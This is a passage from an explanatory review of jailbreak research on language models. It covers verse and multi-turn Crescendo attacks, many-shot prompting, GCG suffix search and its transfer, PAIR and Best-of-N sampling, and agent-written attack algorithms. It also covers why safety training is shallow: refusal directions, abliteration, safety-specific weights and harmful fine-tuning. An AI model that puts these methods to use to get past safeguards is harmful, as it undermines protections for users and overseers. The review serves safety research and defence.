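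Twenty poems by people who were trying to break the models might be unrepresentative, so the researchers also had DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse. These worked in about 43% of cases. The larger set is better evidence because it includes the same requests in prose for comparison and all of them were converted with the same instruction. The paper is inconsistent about how much the verse added. Its abstract gives success rates up to 18 times those of prose, while its introduction gives up to three times.

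Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and human annotators who checked 600 answers mostly agreed with them. But all three judges were also among the 25 models under test. The definition of an unsafe answer was also wide. It included answers that went along with a harmful request as well as those that gave usable instructions, so 62% should not be read as the share of poems that yielded something dangerous. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) points out that the study was still a preprint without peer review in December 2025.

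Even so, the result is striking for models released more than two years after Wei and colleagues described the problem. The researchers call their technique universal, meaning it unlocks a wide range of harmful answers, and the poems worked across several kinds of harm, from cyberattacks to manipulation. Wei and colleagues had tested an attack they labelled "poems", which worked for 12% of requests on both models they tested. The two studies used different requests, models and judges, so the difference in success rates doesn't show that models have become weaker against verse.

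### Conversations that escalate

A multi-turn attack spreads a jailbreak over several messages. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, the multi-turn attack that most later work builds on. It begins with an innocuous question about the subject and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, each of which refers to what the model has just written. No single message needs to be harmful. The Microsoft researchers attribute the effect to the model's tendency to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially its own. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door sales technique.

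Researchers tested Crescendo by hand on ten tasks and seven systems, with up to four attempts at each task. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations, although two of them then triggered an output filter. Some tasks were much more dangerous than others. One asked for a methamphetamine recipe, while others asked for a profane rant about inflation and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife. The score therefore shows that the models' refusals could be overcome, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the answers could do.

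The researchers also built an automated version, in which one language model conducts the conversation and GPT-4 judges the result. A second round of judging catches errors in the first. On a standard set of harmful requests, the automated version beat the other methods they tested by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro.

Later defences have helped less against Crescendo than against attacks in a single message. One of them, circuit breakers, trains a model to divert its internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a language model judged 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on a model with this defence to be successful. Its judgments did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so they repeated five of the attacks by hand to check them.

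Russinovich and colleagues explain that it is hard to train models on harmful conversations as well as harmful requests, because each of the attacker's messages depends on the model's previous answer. A fixed set of recorded conversations therefore doesn't show what an attacker would do next with a different model. *THRD* (2026) lists several successors to the earlier attacks, including Tempest, which follows many branches of a conversation at once and builds on small concessions from the model, and X-Teaming, which uses separate AI agents to plan, improve and check an attack.

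### Long runs of examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability, called in-context learning. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and puts their own question at the end. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), the attack works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and depends on the model's size and how much text it can take in at once rather than on any company's training method.

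The effect grows in a regular way. If p(n) is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer after n examples, then −log p(n) follows a power law:

−log p(n) ≈ C · n^(−α)

C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. The left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Under a power law, every doubling of the number of examples shrinks the left side by the same proportion. If α were 0.3, each doubling would shrink it by about 19%. Anil and colleagues discovered the relationship, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

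A power law has no threshold below which the model is safe. It also lets researchers use short prompts to estimate what would happen with prompts longer than a model can accept today. Developers have kept extending the amount of text their models can read, which leaves room for more examples. Russinovich and colleagues describe the attack as needing more than 100 examples.

### Searching with gradients

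The families so far began with people who had an idea about what might work. An attacker with a model's weights can let an algorithm look instead. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the harmful request as it is and search for a string of tokens, a suffix, to add after it. They don't search for a particular harmful answer, since there are many ways to answer a question. They look for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin by agreeing:

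choose s to minimise L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the harmful request and the rest of the prompt, s is the suffix, and y is an opening in which the model agrees to answer. The loss L(s) falls as y becomes more probable. The formula is a mathematical version of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues describe, with an optimiser instead of a person searching for the suffix.

The search is difficult because tokens are discrete, so an algorithm can't adjust them gradually, and there are too many possible suffixes to try them all. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements at each position would lower the loss. It then runs the model on a sample of these candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting suffixes often look like gibberish.

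A single suffix can work on many requests. The researchers optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others, counting an answer as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task. The suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more carefully to refuse. An older method, which considered replacements at only one position at a time, succeeded on 35% with Llama 2.

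### When do attacks transfer to closed models?

Suffixes optimised on open-weight models can also work against closed models, even though nobody outside the company can compute a closed model's gradients. Zou and colleagues sent such suffixes to closed models with 388 harmful requests, and counted a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked. The rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 47.9% for Claude 1, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of the four models answered more than 8%. At least for the models of 2023, these results contradict Russinovich and colleagues, who say that the lack of gradients makes optimised suffixes ineffective against models such as GPT-4.

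Some of the difference between models probably comes from shared training data. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why suffixes found on Vicuna did so well on OpenAI's models. A suffix also transfers better if it works on several models at once. Adding a second family of open-weight models to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, though on GPT-4 it fell slightly. After a certain point, further optimisation fits the suffix more closely to the models it was made on, and its success on other models declines.

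Even when a suffix fails, a person may need to do only a little more work to get an answer. One of the researchers allowed himself 30 seconds to reword each request that GPT-3.5 had still refused, and got nearly all of them answered.

An attack that works on one model may fail on another. Automatically generated attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time on Claude 2, and a persona written by people worked for 75% of requests on GPT-4 but none on Claude v1.3. Poems have transferred better. Bisconti and colleagues didn't write theirs for a particular model, so the poems weren't fitted too closely to one. An attack is most likely to transfer if it exploits something that many companies' models share, such as safety examples written mostly in plain prose.

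### Language models as attackers

Attackers can also use a second language model to write jailbreaks, instead of using gradients or writing them by hand. In PAIR, an attacker model sends the target a jailbreak and revises it if the target refuses. This requires no special hardware or access to the target's weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR finds jailbreaks within 20 messages, more than 250 times fewer than GCG needs. PAIR's jailbreaks are also in ordinary language, so people can read and reuse them.

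The original PAIR paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), found that the method worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Gemini Pro but struggled against Llama 2, Claude 1 and Claude 2, whose developers had done more safety fine-tuning. An attacker model can only find prompts it is able to generate, and a text-only attacker gets little information from a flat refusal.

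Language models should get better at jailbreaking as they become more capable. Wei and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to pick out the sensitive words in a request so that they could disguise them. This worked for 34% of requests on GPT-4 itself and 59% on Claude v1.3. They expected an arms race in which models would help to defeat their own safeguards. X-Teaming's planners and Crescendo's automated version move in that direction. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, could run the whole attack, since it can plan a conversation and change the plan when the target refuses.

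### What do a hundred attempts buy?

The simplest automated attack is to keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly change the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, keeping it readable, and send new variations until one gets an answer. Sending the identical request repeatedly succeeds much less often. Even a successful variation worked only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again.

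If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 1,000 attempts it is above 99.99%. Under these assumptions, a model that refuses 99 times out of 100 offers almost no protection against an attacker who can automate many attempts.

Hughes and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024. When each request was sent once and unchanged, only one (0.6%) got a harmful answer. With 100 variations of each request, at least one attempt succeeded for 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 for 78%. If every request had been equally easy, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have meant near-certain success after 1,000, but more than a fifth of the requests still had not gotten a harmful answer after 10,000.

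Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the reason in the same data. Attempts at any one request behave like independent draws. If each attempt at request i succeeds with probability p_i, the probability of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. But p_i varies enormously between requests, so attempts are not independent across the whole set. A failure is evidence that the request is one of the hard ones and that the next attempt will probably fail too.

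In an invented example, half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.01% chance, so the average is still about 1%. This produces a curve close to the real one.

| Attempts per request | All requests at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0.01% | Measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.6% (request unchanged) |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 41% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% | – |
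| 6,000 | over 99.9% | 73% | 74% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 82% | 78% |

After 100 failures on a request in this example, there is an 88% chance that it belongs to the hard half, and the chance that the next attempt works has dropped from 1% to about 0.25%. The real requests don't fall into two neat groups, of course. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a smooth spread with enough very hard requests produces the curve that Hughes and colleagues reported, in which the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts follows

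−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The measurements at 100 and 10,000 attempts give b ≈ 0.28. If the law continued to hold, getting the model to answer 90% of the requests would take more than 200,000 attempts per request. Hughes and colleagues used such fits to predict the rate at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

Meta's Llama 3 8B was the exception, and it supports the explanation. The attack's success rate on this model rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request eventually succeeded, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated the attack on the same model and counted 26,946 successes in 795,000 attempts, or 3.4%.

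In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that there is a true power law. In his model the exponent rises with the number of attempts, so the remaining requests succeed after fewer attempts than a fixed exponent would predict. If he is right, 200,000 is too high. He fitted five numbers to experiments with up to 100 variations and predicted the results at 10,000, which is a good test. But he used small open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most of the experiments he added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the weights. It is still unknown whether his curve also fits the large closed models. Both sides accept that the success rate on one attempt is a poor predictor of the rate after thousands, and this matters more to a defender than the disagreement.

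Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to err. If it misclassifies one refusal in 10,000 as a harmful answer, then 10,000 attempts at each request will produce at least one false success for 63% of the requests, even on a model that always refuses. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent success by hand for this reason, though they also counted partial answers as successes.

Best-of-N jailbreaking repeats a request with small variations until one succeeds. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and achieved a 50% success rate. The method also combines well with other techniques. Adding many-shot jailbreaking cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. However, a company may notice thousands of near-identical requests from one account.

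### Agents that write new attack algorithms

In PAIR, a language model writes the attack text, while *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write the search algorithm. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published methods, most of them based on GCG, and a program that scored new methods using a fixed amount of computation. The agent proposed a variation, programmed it, ran it and read the result, repeating this about 100 times in a run. The best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests against an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best published one.

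Another experiment tested whether the agent's algorithms would generalize to a different model and task. The agent had developed them on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, by trying to make the models produce random tokens. The researchers then used the best algorithm on a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. It made the model print a word of the attacker's choice in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after extensive tuning. This was a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, because the word was harmless. The algorithm also had to compute a new suffix using the large model's weights, so it could not be used directly on a closed model.

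The agents made most of their progress by recombining and adjusting parts of known methods, and they rarely came up with new ideas. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The researchers suspect that their set-up is partly to blame, because the agent could learn only from complete runs and not from partly tested ideas. Even so, recombination was enough to beat every published method they tested, and the combinations of simple tricks that broke GPT-4 in 2023 were not original either.

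*Claudini* argues that developers should test every new defence against this kind of automated attack before claiming that it works. The researchers have released all the algorithms their agents found, so anyone who repeats the exercise will have more algorithms to start from.

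## Why is safety fine-tuning so easy to bypass?

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation describe which requests get past safety fine-tuning. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt inferred both from closed models' answers, so they could not identify what fails inside the network. Researchers with open weights can compare a model before and after safety training, and they have found that the training changes the network much less than the model's behaviour suggests.

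### A few tokens deep

A model that begins its answer with "I cannot" rarely goes on to give harmful instructions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly exploits this pattern. It makes the model likely to open with a refusal but barely changes its predictions for the rest of a harmful answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

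Their main test set contains 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers on a five-point harm scale, and the researchers report the share that received the worst score. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96% of the time. The researchers then forced base models to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma-7B. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that refusals tend to continue as refusals, so supplying the first few words is enough to make it refuse.

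This shows that the shortcut would work, but not that developers' training takes it. To check, the researchers gave a safety-trained model and its base model the same harmful request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the same harmful answer. Each model then assigns a probability to every token v that could come next, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

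D_k = Σ_v p_tuned(v) · log( p_tuned(v) / p_base(v) )

The divergence D_k is zero when the trained model and its base give the same probabilities, and it grows as they differ. Suppose there are only two possible openings, a refusal and an agreement. If the base model refuses with probability 10% and the trained model with probability 96%, the divergence is 0.96 · log 9.6 + 0.04 · log 0.044, or about 2.05. For both the Llama and the Gemma models, the measured divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

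This result is unsurprising given how models are usually trained. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, not partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, so once nearly all its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, the training has little chance to penalise harmful continuations.

If the protection is only in the opening of an answer, an attacker only needs to get past that opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 42% of requests, up from almost none. Zou and colleagues exploited the same weakness with suffixes optimised to make the model start by agreeing. Shallow alignment also helps explain why repeated attempts work. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, and an answer that happens not to start with a refusal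 may never refuse later.

The proposed remedy is to train on the missing cases. The researchers further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The rates below are shares of the 330 requests.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
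|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied randomness | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Further training on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The remedy reduced the quality of the model's answers only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the treated model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the treatment. The remedy nearly eliminated the attack that most resembles its own training examples, but suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests, and harmful training worked on more than half. The researchers had no access to Meta's training data, so they could only patch a finished model. Safety training that included examples like theirs from the start might do better.

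Another of their experiments is stronger evidence for the explanation. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88% after only six updates to the weights, and the first few tokens changed most. The researchers then repeated the attack with a penalty on departures from the original model's predictions. When the penalty was strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest, the final rate was 4.6%. When it was weak everywhere, the rate was 86.2%. Protecting five positions therefore preserved most of the model's refusals. (This only helps a developer who controls the training, since anyone who holds the weights can leave the penalty out.)

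Safety training gives some protection beyond the first few tokens of a response, so calling it "shallow" can mislead. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed harmful text at each token position in three models. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 on the paper's scale with a standard method, and 9.0 when the training examples were presented in stages.

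Shallow alignment explains what happens after a model begins to comply with a harmful request, but not why it begins to comply when the request is written as a poem or in Base64, yet refuses the same request in plain prose. To explain that, researchers have to look at what the model computes before it writes anything.

### A direction that governs refusal

As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so researchers can check whether harmful and harmless requests end up in different places. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they do, and that a request's position along the line between those places largely determines whether a model refuses it.

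Their method is simple arithmetic. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

They did this at each layer and at each token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They then tested the resulting candidates on other requests and chose as the model's refusal direction the one that controlled refusals best while changing little else.

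They used it in two ways. Adding r to the activations on a harmless request moves them towards the harmful average. Removing the direction, which they call directional ablation, erases whatever part of an activation x lies along it. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, with a harmful average of (4, 3) and a harmless average of (1, −1). The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation x = (5, 5) has a component along r̂ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from x leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is zero. The component at right angles to r̂ stays 1, so any information stored there survives. Conversely, adding r to the harmless average gives the harmful average, (4, 3).

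In a real model, removing this direction leaves information in thousands of other dimensions, so it can stop refusals without ruining the model. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and a safety classifier found many more unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, and its response stated that yoga could be dangerous.

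The modified models kept most of their abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell more consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Users can make the same change permanent by editing the weights, which produces an "abliterated" model.

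To see whether text attacks also suppress the refusal direction, the researchers added an adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B to 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced the refusal direction in the model's activations to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length had almost no effect. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction now drew on the suffix instead of the request. This is a plausible explanation of how gibberish can stop a refusal, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one very small model.

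The single direction does not explain every refusal. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of 159 harmful requests without a system prompt, but to only 23% with Meta's standard system prompt. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 63% and 4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Meta's prompt contains safety instructions, but further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain the lower rates.

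### One direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a search instead of subtracting averages. Their algorithm adjusts a direction until adding it makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They then looked for groups of directions that all have these properties.

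They found such groups, which form what they call concept cones, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative weights, so it includes infinitely many directions between them. The cones had up to five dimensions, although their directions worked less reliably as the number of dimensions rose. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

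Several directions could still act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles, because the network mixes them as it computes. They therefore used a stricter test of independence, in which removing either direction must leave the other's presence unchanged throughout the network. Several directions in the same model came close to meeting it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made the model answer more harmful requests, and removing four or more worked better than removing the direction found by subtraction.

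A search this powerful might find directions that a model never uses. The researchers partly answered this objection by optimising suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so text can affect that direction too. But the algorithm learned every direction from the same example answers, so it is hard to tell how different the mechanisms are. The earlier finding is useful either way, because removing one direction is usually enough to stop most refusals, even if removing a different one would also work.

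The term "refusal" also covers different behaviors. A model may decline because a request is dangerous, because it can't do the task or because the question is unclear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions were distinct, with the safety-related ones closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of internal features shared by all refusals, while other features determine the style of the refusal.

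A more important distinction is between recognising harm and refusing. Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and they acknowledge that it might therefore represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) avoids part of this ambiguity by comparing requests that the model refused with requests it didn't, on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues extracted two separate directions in 2025. One appears at the end of the request and tracks harmfulness, and the other, just after it, tracks refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

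### A small share of the weights

Activations change with every prompt, but the weights that produce them stay fixed. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for refusals in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. (Their first author is not the Wei who described the two failure modes.)

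Researchers estimated how much each weight mattered by calculating how much the model's prediction error would change if that weight were set to zero. They did this once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. These safety-specific weights made up about 3% of the total. Using a second method, they divided each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of them were specific to safety.

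Deleting these weights raised the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from zero to over 90%. The researchers counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so some of those answers may have been useless. They describe the loss of ability as mild, but they require only that the average score on six standard tests stay above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original. Guessing alone would score about 0.38, so a model at 0.5 has lost over a third of its advantage over guessing. One of the edits based on ranks kept the average at 0.58, and 71% of plain harmful requests still succeeded.

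To arrive at the 3%, the researchers had to leave out the weights that safety shares with the model's other abilities. When they deleted the weights that mattered most for refusals without leaving out the shared ones, the average score fell to about 0.35, so the model was no longer much use for anything. Refusing a request takes many of the same abilities as everything else the model does, such as understanding the request and writing a sentence.

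Freezing the weights most relevant to safety mostly failed to preserve it during further training, which suggests that safety doesn't depend on those weights alone. After training on just 10 harmless examples, the model answered 53% of harmful requests. Freezing about two-thirds of the weights, starting with the most safety-relevant, cut this to 23%. With 100 examples, the rate was 94% without freezing and 89% with it. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that the training created new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. The small share of safety-relevant weights therefore explains why someone can cut refusals out of a model, but not why a little more training makes them disappear. The study covers only one family of models from 2023.

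### Drifting back towards pretraining

A model is trained on vastly more text in pretraining than in safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that, because of this difference, a model that undergoes further training keeps what it learned in pretraining and loses what it learned in safety training. The paper calls this elasticity.

Their argument relies on the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits, so the length of the code measures how well the model fits each dataset. Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (safety training) and an even smaller disturbance D₃. As D₃ grows, the fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes:

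(rate of loss on D₂) / (rate of loss on D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

The relation holds up to a constant factor. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the model would lose its fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring far more than the stiff one.

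Their experiments follow the predicted pattern. When a model was trained to reverse its original alignment, its aligned behaviour declined quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. If this continues at larger scales, bigger models will need proportionately more safety training to keep the same protection.

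The theorem describes an idealised learner that compresses all three datasets together, and it assumes that the datasets are independent and that their contents follow a particular statistical distribution. Real training happens in stages, and the most recent examples can have a disproportionate influence. The experiment by Qi and colleagues with the five protected tokens is also hard to explain by the quantity of data alone. Both runs used the same amount of safety data, yet a penalty on a few token positions preserved most of the refusals. Elasticity may explain why models are pulled back towards pretraining, but developers can counter that pull by protecting the right token positions.

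### Can rare behaviour always be prompted out?

These findings don't show that jailbreaks are unavoidable, since better training might spread safety more deeply and widely. But in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) prove, within a simplified framework, that if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompt will still bring it out, and that longer prompts can do so with greater probability.

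The framework treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and an ill-behaved one. Let α be the weight on the ill-behaved writer, which safety training makes very small. The prompt then works as evidence about which of them is writing. In a simple version, suppose an attacker can find sentences that are each e^β times more likely to come from the ill-behaved writer. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of that writer are

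odds = (α / (1 − α)) · e^(βn)

With α at one in a million and β = 1, the odds exceed 1:1 after 14 sentences. If training reduces α a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs 21 sentences. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so each thousandfold reduction in α adds only seven sentences, and the attack becomes impossible only if α = 0.

Almost any behaviour meets the condition of being "not impossible", because language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. The result therefore depends mainly on the mixture assumption, that the model contains a separate ill-behaved component whose influence grows with each sentence. This may not be true of real networks. For example, a developer could train a model to treat a long run of harmful text as a reason to refuse, in which case adding more of that text would make harmful output less likely.

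Many-shot jailbreaking broadly fits the mixture theory, since harmful answers become more likely as the examples accumulate. But the measured curve follows a power law, while the simple version of the theory predicts an eventual exponential approach to certainty, which is much faster. Real models do not seem to combine the evidence the way the simple version assumes.

The result also shows only that a prompt exists. People may not be able to find it, it might be longer than the model can read, and a classifier could still block the answer. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on safety fine-tuning alone, but a much weaker one against a whole system of safeguards.

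### What the explanations predict

The explanations make different predictions about attacks that use text and attacks that change the weights.

| Explanation | Text attacks | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | Work if they secure an agreeing opening | A little training undoes refusals, starting with the first tokens |
| Refusal directions | Work if they weaken the directions | Removing the directions stops refusals at little cost |
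| Small share of weights | No clear prediction | Deleting the weights stops refusals; freezing them should preserve refusals, but mostly didn't |
| Drift towards pretraining | No prediction | Any further training tends to erode safety, more so in larger models |
| Mixture theory | A long enough prompt always exists | No prediction |

Two of the explanations may describe the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in the tokens just before the model generates the first word of its answer. Qi and colleagues found that safety training has its largest effect at the same point. Both results would follow if one narrow signal determined how the answer opens and the opening determined the rest.

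For text attacks, the biggest open question is whether a jailbroken model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it and answers anyway. Mismatched generalisation suggests that the model fails to recognise harm in at least some cases, such as requests in unusual encodings. Competing objectives suggests that the model recognises the harm but something else outweighs it. The separate directions for harmfulness and refusal support the second explanation for some attacks. Wei, Huang and colleagues also support it with their finding that information about harm was widespread in Llama 2 7B Chat, while refusal depended on a small part of the model. More than half of the attention heads carried enough information to tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy, yet deleting the most informative heads was a poor way to isolate safety.

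*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found similar evidence partway through harmful answers. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examined the model's activations there. At that marker, harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the text grew longer, though the signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. A purely shallow account would not predict this, because the model's internal evidence of harm grew at the depth where safety training had the least effect on its output. The model therefore lacked a reliable connection between that evidence and its output.

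Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared the activations of several open-weight models on jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts. They found consistent differences that a simple classifier could use to tell the two apart. One of the models was GPT-J, a base model with no safety training, so the classifier may be detecting the unusual form of jailbreak prompts as well as any harm in them. If so, it would be less useful against an attack that looks ordinary, such as a slowly escalating conversation. Kadali and Papalexakis also caution that a layer where the prompts are easy to separate may not be the layer that causes the jailbreak.

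They then used these differences to defend an abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 8B, meaning one with its refusal direction edited out. For each prompt, the system skipped the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. The edit had evidently left other usable information about the attack in the network.

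A developer who runs a closed model could use such signals alongside the model's refusals, but would have to test them against each kind of attack separately. Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and need different defences.

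## How is safety training removed from models with public weights?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove most of its refusals in three main ways: training it further on a few harmful examples, rewarding it for complying, or suppressing the direction in its internal activations linked to refusal. The altered model then answers plainly worded harmful requests from anyone who downloads it. An attacker who works with text alone has to get past the model's refusals again with every request.

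### Training on a few harmful examples

Fine-tuning can reverse a model's safety training. Someone pairs harmful requests with answers that comply, then trains the model on them until such answers become likely. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how few examples this takes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. As in the 2024 study of shallow alignment, they tested each model on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The rates below are the shares of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harm score, before and after fine-tuning.

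| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

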